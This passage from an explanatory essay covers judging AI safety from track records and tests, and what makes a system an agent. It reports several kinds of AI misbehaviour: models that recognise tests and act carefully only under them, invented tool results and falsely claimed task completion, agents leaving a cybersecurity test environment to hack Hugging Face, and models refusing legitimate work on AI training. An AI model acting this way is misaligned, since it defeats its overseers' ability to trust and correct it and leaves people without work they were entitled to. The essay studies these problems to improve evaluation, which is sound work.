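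The record on serious injuries gives some indirect evidence about deaths, because a car that avoids nearly all serious crashes will probably avoid many fatal ones too. Waymo's researchers also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But inferring fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries assumes that about the same proportion of serious crashes are fatal for Waymo's cars as for human drivers. Waymo's three or so serious crashes presumably include the two fatal ones, which would be a high proportion, though three crashes are too few to show much. Waymo's cars seem likely to reduce deaths, but the evidence is much weaker than for injuries.

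Some frequent events are poor substitutes for rare ones. Companies have often reported how many miles their test cars drive between disengagements, when a human takes over. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) think it wrong to treat this figure as a measure of safety. As a car improves, its human supervisor may trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers may become rarer partly because the supervisor misses occasions that need one. Likewise, if the clerk at the small firm corrects fewer payments each month, the software may be making fewer errors or the clerk may be catching fewer of them.

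### Records with missing detail

Waymo publishes more than it has to. American companies must report crashes involving driverless cars but don't have to report how far the cars drive, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most of these companies. Tesla also removes the description of what happened from its crash reports.

Missing detail can make a system look more reliable than the full record would justify, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers a safety monitor that can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. Whether the log distinguishes the two kinds of failure makes no difference until the monitor fails. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know which kind occurred may conclude that a moderate number of further successes would restore confidence, while one who does know may need about a thousand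 times as many, or may find that no number is enough.

This happens because the assessor's evidence may be compatible with a good monitor that never makes one particular kind of mistake. If the monitor then makes that mistake, the least favourable reading is that it was never a good monitor, and later successes cannot rule that reading out. An assessor cannot see this problem in a log that merges the two kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad propose doing the calculation for every combination of failures that fits the log and accepting the lowest resulting confidence. The owner of the invoice system can avoid the difficulty more easily by recording whether each wrong payment came from a misread amount, a duplicate or a forgery.

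### What a software update does

Strictly speaking, every update resets the count to zero, because the record belongs to the old version. If the vendor updates the invoice system every month, each version makes only about 4,200 payments, and even a month without errors rules out only error rates above one in 1,400. Counting alone could therefore never support the claim of one in 10,000 for any version.

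Waymo's figures combine all its software releases. The company explains that dividing the miles between releases would leave too few for each, and that road safety researchers commonly pool versions of a technology, sometimes across manufacturers. More than half of the miles date from after September 2025, so the total reflects recent software more than old. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether Waymo has made roads safer so far, but it is much less informative about the version installed last week. Suppose one release had driven 20 million miles without a serious crash. That would rule out rates above 0.15 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, so the record would show that the release was at least 30 per cent better than human drivers, but not that it was 95 per cent better.

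Few people would throw away the whole old record, since most updates change little. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case by asking how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90 per cent confident beforehand that it met its design goal. The numbers of payments below come from applying the same formula to the invoice system after its old version had made 7,500 correct payments.

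| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further correct payments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None | None |
| 99 per cent | 19 million | 2,100 |
| 80 per cent | 170 million | 19,000 |

A one per cent doubt about the update means the firm needs about ten more days of correct payments, and a 20 per cent doubt means it needs more than three more months. The last row requires more than the 69 million miles the old version needed because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence that the old version met a demanding goal, but has only 80 per cent confidence that the new one is no worse.

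Driving the old version further helps only up to a point. In the worst case, the old version was nearly perfect and the update spoiled it, and a longer clean record for the old version makes the first half of that more likely. So the assessor also needs evidence about the change itself. The same problem arises when a car moves to a new city, except that the doubt is about the roads rather than the software. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in their first 8.6 million miles around Atlanta, but drivers who crashed at the human rate would have had about a 15 per cent chance of matching that record.

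Robab Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 2024 that evidence from using an old version can strengthen claims about a new one when data on the new one are scarce, provided there is prior reason to think the software may have no faults. Peter Bishop and colleagues proposed in 2022 that companies introduce cars in stages, so that the early risk is limited to a small fleet and each period of safe driving supports a larger fleet in the next stage. Salako and Muhammad accept that their results on missing detail hold only between major updates.

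The owner of the invoice system could ask the vendor to run the new version on last year's 50,000 invoices and compare the results with the old version's. If the two versions disagree on 40 invoices, someone can examine those 40 in an afternoon. On invoices like last year's, the new version can be worse only where the versions differ, so this comparison is much better evidence about the update than another month of counting would be. It would not show how the new version handles a kind of fraud that nobody tried last year.

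The vendor's history of updates is also a track record. If 50 updates in a row have left the system no worse, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate of harmful updates at no more than 6 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 such updates in a row, or 25 years of monthly ones. Waymo tests each new version against set criteria and makes a safety case before its cars use it on the road, rather than relying on its record to approve the release. Confidence in the newest software therefore depends largely on how well those tests predict its behaviour on the road.

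## When a system may behave differently under test

A test predicts how a system will behave later only if the test cases resemble the later ones in everything that affects its behaviour. Running a new version of the invoice system on last year's invoices works well because next month's invoices will mostly be similar. But a test can mislead if its mix of cases differs from what the system will handle later, or if the system recognises the test and behaves differently.

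### When the system recognises the test

The wrong mix is the easier problem to fix. Of last year's 50,000 payments, 250 followed a change of bank details, and four of the year's five errors were among them. If the vendor's test invoices included no such changes, the vendor would find an error rate of about one in 50,000, a fifth of the rate the firm gets. To correct this, the vendor can test the two kinds of payment separately and combine the results in the firm's own proportions:

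0.995 × (1/49,750) + 0.005 × (4/250) = 1/10,000

This works as long as someone knows which features affect errors and how common they are.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A system that pays invoices may recognise a test because the invoices have old dates or come from suppliers that don't exist, or because the vendor's dummy bank confirms every payment instantly. Suppose the vendor trained the system by rewarding it for clearing invoices quickly and penalising any errors that testers noticed. The system might then learn to check new bank details only when it finds signs of a test. This could happen without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and to limit their exhaust fumes properly only during those tests.

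Suppose the invoice system makes the check only when it recognises a test. After a bank change, it gets 1.6 per cent of payments wrong without the check and none wrong with it. If it never recognised a test, it would make about 16 errors in 1,000 test payments of this kind, and its chance of a perfect score would be about one in ten million. If it recognised 99 per cent of the tests, only about ten of the 1,000 could reveal an error, and its chance of a perfect score would be 85 per cent. If it recognised them all, a perfect score would be certain.

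More testing would not help in that last case. An owner might start out thinking there is a 90 per cent chance that the system is always careful and a 10 per cent chance that it is careful only under test. The system would get a perfect score either way, so after a million perfect test payments the owner should still give the second possibility a 10 per cent chance.

### Replaying real conversations

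*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI tried to avoid both problems by testing new models on real conversations. They took ChatGPT users' conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content, inventing the results of a software tool, and claiming to have finished a task without doing so. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and could later compare the forecast with the real rate. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

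OpenAI's older tests use prompts that have made its models misbehave before, and they cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of one of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in seven. Three of the older tests' six wrong predictions were about extremist content, which no model produced in those tests, so the predicted change was zero. For smaller changes neither method was much use, with the simulation right in eight of 14 cases and the older tests in nine.

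The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Williams and colleagues compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a baseline that assumed every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer than the baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better overall on the preregistered scoring rule. It was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

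| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate for tool results more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it became about three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

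To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own period of use. The largest errors remained even though the conversations were now of the right kind, so the cause was mostly the software surrounding the model. If that software had matched the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even real conversations can therefore make a poor test if something else that affects behaviour differs from real use. Williams and colleagues think they have since fixed the main mismatch.

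They also finalized these forecasts only after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at how it was behaving. The forecasts they registered before the release were also no more accurate than assuming no change.

The simulated conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests were. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it identified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the traditional tests as tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It classified simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones.

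Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. Testing whether an unreleased agent deletes files by giving it real ones risks losing those files, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using some 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

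The invoice vendor would need a dummy bank as slow and unreliable as the real one. It would be simpler for the owner to post forged bank letters to the firm itself and have the gate stop any payment to the accounts given in the letters. The system would be unlikely to recognise the letters as tests, because they would arrive with the firm's ordinary mail.

Neither method is likely to reveal very rare failures. A model that did something catastrophic once in ten million conversations would have only about a one-in-ten chance of doing it in a million simulated conversations. Old conversations also cannot show what a model will do with powers that earlier models did not have.

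### Tests for sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, a rarer and more serious kind of misbehaviour. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the user and simulated the tools' responses.

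Some of the research was meant to change behaviour that a misaligned model might try to protect, such as resisting replacement. The researchers also varied the kind of work, whether the model was helping to change itself or another model, and whether it worked with a user or alone.

They found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people who read a sample of those judged them all to be false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example on the grounds that an AI system should not take part in its own training. A refusal may be inconvenient, but the supervisor can see it. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the institute's staff with their real work, so the refusals were not confined to the tests.

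Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might suspect a test. The surroundings may look artificial, or the task may be so sensitive that a test seems likely. To make the surroundings realistic, they copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On ordinary tasks, the best model could distinguish the imitation from the institute's real use of Claude Code only 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But on the sabotage tasks, models could still tell the difference, and they often cited the high stakes.

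A test may still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspicious. If real opportunities for sabotage look equally suspicious, a model that behaves well because it suspects a test will also behave well in real use. If the invoice system is careful with every strange bank letter because any of them might be a test, the firm is safe from forgeries. But this protection ends once the system can reliably tell tests from real cases. Souly and colleagues accept that they could have missed a model that sabotages only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

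Counting how often a model mentions tests is a poor way of measuring how often it recognises them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AISI compared Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, such mentions fell from 11 to 2.3 per cent. Yet when asked after a test whether it had been one, Opus 4.6 identified it 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. This supports METR's suspicion that Opus 4.6 had recognised many of Anthropic's test scenarios. When it reasoned before acting, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, but this difference may not mean that Opus 4.5 recognised fewer tests.

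### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied recognition and behaviour separately in 37 openly downloadable models. They first asked the models to sort 500 chat transcripts into tests and real use, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in earlier research.

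Much of this ability was sensitivity to format. The best score was only 0.62 on a set of prompts in which some tests looked like casual chat and some real requests looked like exam questions. Several models that had done well before did no better than chance.

The researchers then gave 35 of the models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and with four different framings. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing changed the compliance rate by a statistically significant amount. On average, the models complied with 18 per cent of the original requests and 13 per cent when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the answer. Compliance also fell, to 12 per cent, when the prompt said that the situation was real, so the drop under the grader warning may not have been a response to being tested. Perhaps both framings made the requests seem more serious. Calling the situation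 hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, by 30 percentage points in one of them.

Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. The models that were best at spotting tests were the least affected by the framing of harmful requests. One would expect the opposite if recognising tests made models behave differently in them.

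Other evidence is mixed. According to Donnelly and colleagues, one group of researchers found that adding or removing remarks about tests in a model's reasoning had at most small effects on open models' answers. Another group found that doing so changed how often models took covert actions.

So recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, and it may not improve it. This is somewhat reassuring about models in general, but it does not show how any particular system will behave. The open models were fairly small, and telling a model about a grader is different from the model working out for itself that it is being tested. The owner of the invoice system needs to know whether that system behaves differently under test, and most of the tests that could show this are ones it might recognise.

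### Evidence about goals and internal workings

Systems can also respond to a test in ways the test's designers did not plan for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the environment of a cybersecurity test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident.

If a system can respond to being assessed, its assessors need to know both how often it behaves well and why. An invoice system that checks bank details to pay the right people will probably check them when nobody is watching, but one that checks them to satisfy testers may not. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions of this kind that overseers would like to answer, such as whether a model has an objective that it would not admit to if asked.

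The easiest evidence to check is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

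Interpretability research studies a model's activations, the numbers it computes while working, to find out what is happening inside it. A linear probe is a simple method that looks for a pattern in the activations that separates, for example, tests from real use. Nayan and colleagues trained such a probe on questions about whether a model was under its developer's supervision, then tried it on reworded versions. The rewording reduced one model's own accuracy from 58 to 34 per cent, but the probe still scored at least 0.98. The model's activations therefore contained information that its answers did not show.

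A model may contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour, so the researchers tested whether this information did by altering the activations of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing them towards "test" made the model comply with more harmful requests, and pushing them towards "real use" made it comply with fewer, with changes of about 7.5 percentage points. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. This is stronger evidence of an effect on behaviour than a correlation would be, though the direction is again the opposite of the usual fear that models will behave more safely under test.

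*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into ordinary language. The researchers train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured much of the activation's information. When Anthropic used the method to audit Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. This matters because the training rewards descriptions that help the second copy, whether or not they are accurate in the sense a human reader would expect.

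To measure how many cases of silent recognition a method misses, researchers need a model for which they already know when it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues built one by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. The symbol appeared less than 1 per cent of the time when the prompt said that the interaction was not a test, so it seems to track whether the model classifies the interaction as a test.

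The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations that occurred before it appeared. They compared linear probes with two other methods. One converts activations into likely words, and the other uses a second model to answer questions about them. The best version of each of the three methods had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where guessing would again score 0.5. On one set, all three scored close to 0.5. Donnelly and colleagues regard this as a fairly easy trial, because their model relied on obvious signs of a test. However, they studied only one model and did not try the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

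These results can be reconciled with the 0.98 that Nayan and colleagues report because the probes had different tasks. Nayan and colleagues' probe had to distinguish two kinds of question, while Donnelly and colleagues' probes had to determine whether the model had recognised a particular prompt as a test, which is what an assessor needs to know.

As of December 2026, interpretability can supply useful evidence about a model's goals but cannot yet support strong claims about them. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.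 AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits.

For now, such methods are better at giving assessors reasons for doubt than at removing them. If an audit finds that the invoice system represents test invoices differently from real ones and skips checks on the real ones, the owner has a strong reason to distrust its test score. An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence, but still useful. Suppose the audit would catch seven out of ten systems that are careful only under test, as Anthropic's auditors did with models deliberately made to misbehave, and that it never raises a false alarm. A clean result would then reduce the owner's doubt from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. A million perfect test payments could not do that, because a system that is careful only under test would make them too. If accidental faults are harder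 to find than planted ones, and the audit would catch only three in ten, the doubt would fall to about 7 per cent.

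## What makes a system an agent rather than a tool

An auditor who concludes that the invoice system checks bank details only to satisfy its testers is attributing an aim to the software. People readily attribute aims to dogs and bookkeepers, less readily to thermostats, and hardly ever to calculators. Whether this is more than a figure of speech depends on what makes something an agent. Broadly, an agent selects actions to reach goals, while a tool is something people use for their own ends and does not itself count as acting.

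Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, describes a tension between how computing and philosophy use the word "agent". AI researchers often call systems agents without supposing that they have a subjective point of view or much moral responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, a textbook chapter, counts everything from a thermostat to society as an agent. Philosophers typically use a more demanding definition. Under some definitions, learning more about a system can change whether it counts as an agent, while under others nothing an assessor could measure would settle the question.

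### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behavior by treating it "as if it were a rational agent" and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett considers something an agent if this method predicts its behavior well. Someone taking the physical stance instead predicts behavior from the laws of physics and the thing's construction. People using a calculator usually take the design stance, assuming that it will do what its makers intended.

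Taking the intentional stance means predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. This works poorly for a thrown stone, because assuming that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which physics predicts directly. The stance is more useful for a chess computer. Nobody can follow its circuits during a game, but an opponent can often predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win.

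Better evidence can change Dennett's verdict only if it is evidence about prediction. If the owner could predict the invoice system at least as well from "it pays when the invoice matches an order and a delivery record" as from "it wants to pay what the firm owes", the owner could stop describing it as wanting anything. A complete description of the software would not necessarily justify that change. Dennett argued that even a being able to predict people from physics alone would miss a real pattern if it did not see them as having beliefs.

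Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Let *G* be the probability that the agent explanations, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and *D* the probability that the device explanations give to it. An observer who starts out undecided should then believe that

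P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

*G* is a weighted average over many possible goals, and *D* is one over many possible rules. In the most general version, simpler explanations get more weight, and each extra binary digit needed to state a rule halves its weight.

Orseau and colleagues calculated whether a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons was better described as a device or an agent. A device would choose each move from its last move and whatever was in front of it, while an agent would head for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. An agent was still the more likely description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon,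 though 36 would have been enough. Neither description fitted random movement well, but a device was more likely, at 92 per cent.

A system can count as an agent under this method even if it only reacts. One of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead. Stating the rule it follows would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is near the borderline, because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

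Ordinary invoices would provide little evidence about whether the invoice system follows a matching rule or has a goal of paying what the firm owes, since both predict payment. Suppose instead that an invoice carries the wrong order number. The system has only a 1 per cent chance of tracing the right order and paying if it follows the rule, but an 80 per cent chance if it has the goal. If it does this twice, the evidence favours the goal by 6,400 to one. But a longer rule, with a step for tracing wrong numbers, might predict both payments perfectly. If that rule takes ten more binary digits to state, it starts out about 1,000 times less likely than the short rule, and including it reduces the odds in favour of the goal to about 600 to one.

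Evidence about behaviour can therefore easily change this verdict in either direction. However, Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. An engineer who has found the longer rule in the code would give that rule far more weight than the owner would.

### Levels of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria for agency. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Their "autonomy" is narrower than the usual idea of operating without human involvement. An observer applies the criteria at a chosen level of abstraction, which is the set of features the observer takes into account.

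In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) imagines watching various things through a video camera for 30 seconds. A pendulum is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. A thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, so it is not an agent. A person has all three properties.

MENACE, a machine Donald Michie described in 1961, shows how much the choice of level matters. It plays noughts and crosses using 304 matchboxes, one for each position it may face. Each box holds coloured beads that stand for possible moves, and the operator draws one at random. After a loss, the operator removes the bead drawn for each move. After a draw or a win, the operator adds more beads of the colours drawn. As a result, MENACE gradually stops making losing moves.

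Someone who watches a single game sees no learning and has no reason to call MENACE an agent. To someone who watches a tournament, MENACE meets all three criteria, because its play improves. But someone who can also see the boxes and the instructions finds only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. At that level the machine isn't adaptable, so Floridi concludes that it isn't an agent.

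Learning more about a system can therefore be a reason to stop calling it an agent. The owner of the invoice system may see it improve after each correction and call it an agent, while an engineer who sees the fixed procedure behind the improvement does not. Yet Floridi resists the idea that tracing a system's behaviour to its designer must end its moral agency, because neuroscience might one day explain human behaviour just as fully. This is hard to reconcile with the verdict on MENACE unless the engineer's level is the wrong one for moral questions. Floridi holds that people choose a level for a purpose and have to justify that purpose. If so, whether a system counts as an agent depends largely on the purpose, and evidence can only show what is true at the chosen level.

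Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, objects that an octopus's tentacle also meets the three criteria. The tentacles contain about three-fifths of the animal's nervous system. A tentacle works out for itself where to bend when it fetches food, and keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after amputation. But its movements make sense only as part of what the octopus is doing, and the octopus is the agent. Figà-Talamanca thinks AI systems are similar, because their behaviour makes sense only in relation to the people and organisations that use them.

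The comparison fits the invoice system fairly well, but a bookkeeper's work also makes sense only in relation to the firm. The bookkeeper differs in having aims of their own, such as earning a salary, so the objection also needs the claim that AI systems have no such aims. Some accounts of agency, such as one by Barandiaran and colleagues that Figà-Talamanca discusses, require even a minimal agent to have a goal or norm that comes from within the system. Behaviour alone would not show whether a system meets this requirement, because two systems could pursue the same goal equally well even if only one of them had received it from a programmer.

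### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example to criticise definitions that consider only what a system actually does, including that of Orseau and colleagues.

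Their simplest case is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese has a 90 per cent chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. By choosing right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learns this, it will start choosing left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, it should again change its choice. These changes are evidence that the mouse acts as it does because of where its actions lead.

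The test can also help separate what a system values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. It would still adjust to changes in the cheese's location, as long as its choices affected whether it got any. So the mouse values the cheese for its own sake, and its position only as a means of getting it. An assessor could try something similar on an invoice system that may be checking bank details only to satisfy testers. If the system stops checking once it learns that testers no longer record the checks, it was probably checking to get their approval. The experiment would fail if the system recognised it as another test.

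Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with its creation process. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the finished policy generally does not, because nothing updates it after training.

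A language model can change its behaviour in response to new information in its instructions even when its parameters are fixed. Suppose the vendor swaps the effects of the "pay" and "hold" commands on a dummy bank and tells the invoice system about the swap. If the system starts using "hold" to pay genuine invoices, it has adapted without retraining. Failing to adapt would count against agency only if the system had understood the message.

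Better evidence can change the result of this test, but it must come from experiments or from knowledge of how the system works. A long record of correct payments would not be enough, because a fixed rule could produce the same record. The result also depends on which variables the assessor includes in the model. If the invoice vendor takes fees from suppliers who want their money early, the system may pay early for the sake of the fees. An assessor who leaves out the fees may wrongly conclude that the system values early payment for its own sake.

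### Intention, consciousness and reasons

Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act, without asking whether or how artificial agency is possible. Many philosophers would say that agency requires more than the right pattern of behaviour. According to Figà-Talamanca, Donald Davidson argued that agency presupposes intentionality, while others have argued that it requires free will or consciousness.

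*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argues that AI systems are tools, based on a demanding definition of an agent. Under this definition, an agent needs an intention of its own, an internal representation of its situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. According to Rehak, AI systems receive their purposes from outside and, apart from randomness and errors, behave as their developers designed them to. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator changes it, as people do with tools.

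Newer evidence contradicts a factual part of this argument. Rehak denies that AI systems have any internal representation of their situation, but Nayan and colleagues found information inside language models about whether someone was testing them, and changing it in one model altered that model's behaviour. Evidence cannot currently settle whether a system meets the requirement of conscious decision, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Someone who insists on this requirement could know everything about the invoice system's code and behaviour and still not know whether it was an agent.

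Other accounts concern how a system handles reasons. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) mentions two of them. Harry Frankfurt emphasised the ability to reflect on one's own motives, as when a bookkeeper feels tempted to pay a friend early and decides not to. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that responsible agents must be able to recognise and respond to reasons that bear on their actions. Evidence is more relevant to these accounts because an assessor can give a system new reasons and observe what it does, but it is difficult to show that the system recognised them as reasons.

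Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, instead treat agency as a status that emerges from social interaction and can vary with the observer and the legal setting. On this view, better evidence about the software would matter only if it changed how people treated it. They also point out that calling a model an agent can divert blame from the company that made it. This is a good reason to use the label carefully, though a company's motive for using it does not show that it is false.

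### Autonomy and mandates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats agency and autonomy as separate properties. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, though a machine's "intention" may be only an impetus to act. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user's involvement. A program that can only send sums to a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. A program that can browse the web, run code and write documents, but consults its user before each step, has more agency and less autonomy.

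Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The owner of the invoice system is an approver for payments above $5,000 and roughly an observer for the rest. Lowering the limit to $500 would make the system less autonomous without changing its abilities or goals. Good evidence about the system may justify raising the limit, but the system becomes more autonomous only when the owner decides to raise it.

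Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, uses "autonomous" differently. To be an agent, a system must have some degree of perception, intent, constraint and feedback, and some way of weighing what matters at the moment. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation that defines what it may do on their behalf and that they can revoke. Otherwise it is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from someone else.

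The two meanings of autonomy can classify the same system in opposite ways. A coding agent that works alone for a day is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, but delegated by Ferreira's, because the developer who assigned the task can withdraw it. A game-playing program that learns by playing against itself is autonomous by Ferreira's definition, even if its users have to approve every move.

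Having a mandate is also different from having an owner. The vendor may host the invoice system and be able to shut it down, while the firm decides whether the system may pay bills on its behalf. An assessor would find out who holds the mandate by reading the contract rather than testing the software. A mandate does not make something a tool, since a human bookkeeper also works under authority that the firm can revoke.

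### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six cases. The chess engine searches for good moves using built-in rules and does not learn between games. The autopilot holds a course and altitude by a fixed formula. The invoice system uses a language model and learns from the firm's corrections.

| Case | Intentional stance | Three criteria | Agent or device | Causal test | Answers to moral reasons |
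|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely an agent | No, not autonomous | Borderline | No, unless its designers are included | No |
| Chess engine | Agent | No, does not learn | Agent | No, if nobody can change its rules | No |
| Autopilot | Adds little to the design stance | No, does not learn | Probably a device | No, keeps the same formula | No |
| Guide dog | Agent | Yes | Agent | Yes | No |
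| Human bookkeeper | Agent | Yes | Agent | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice system | Probably an agent | Yes, if the code is out of view | Depends on how it handles odd invoices | Yes, if it adapts to news about its commands | Disputed |

People who disagree about whether the chess engine is an agent could all read its code and accept that it plays as if it wanted to win, that it does not learn, and that it would still seek checkmate in a version of chess where checkmate loses. They disagree because their definitions depend on different facts. An opponent choosing a move has good reason to use Dennett's definition, while an engineer worried about how the engine would behave under new rules will find the causal test more useful.

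Some of the disagreement about the invoice system is factual. Filling in its row requires finding out how it handles wrong order numbers and whether it adapts when someone swaps its commands. Even with that evidence, people could disagree about which column to use, and about whether to count the software alone or together with the vendor that trains it.

Ranking the cases by autonomy, in Feng and colleagues' sense, would put them in a different order. A thermostat that runs for years without anyone touching it is more autonomous than a new bookkeeper who has to ask before every payment, but the thermostat is much less of an agent on every definition in the table.

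### What moral agency adds

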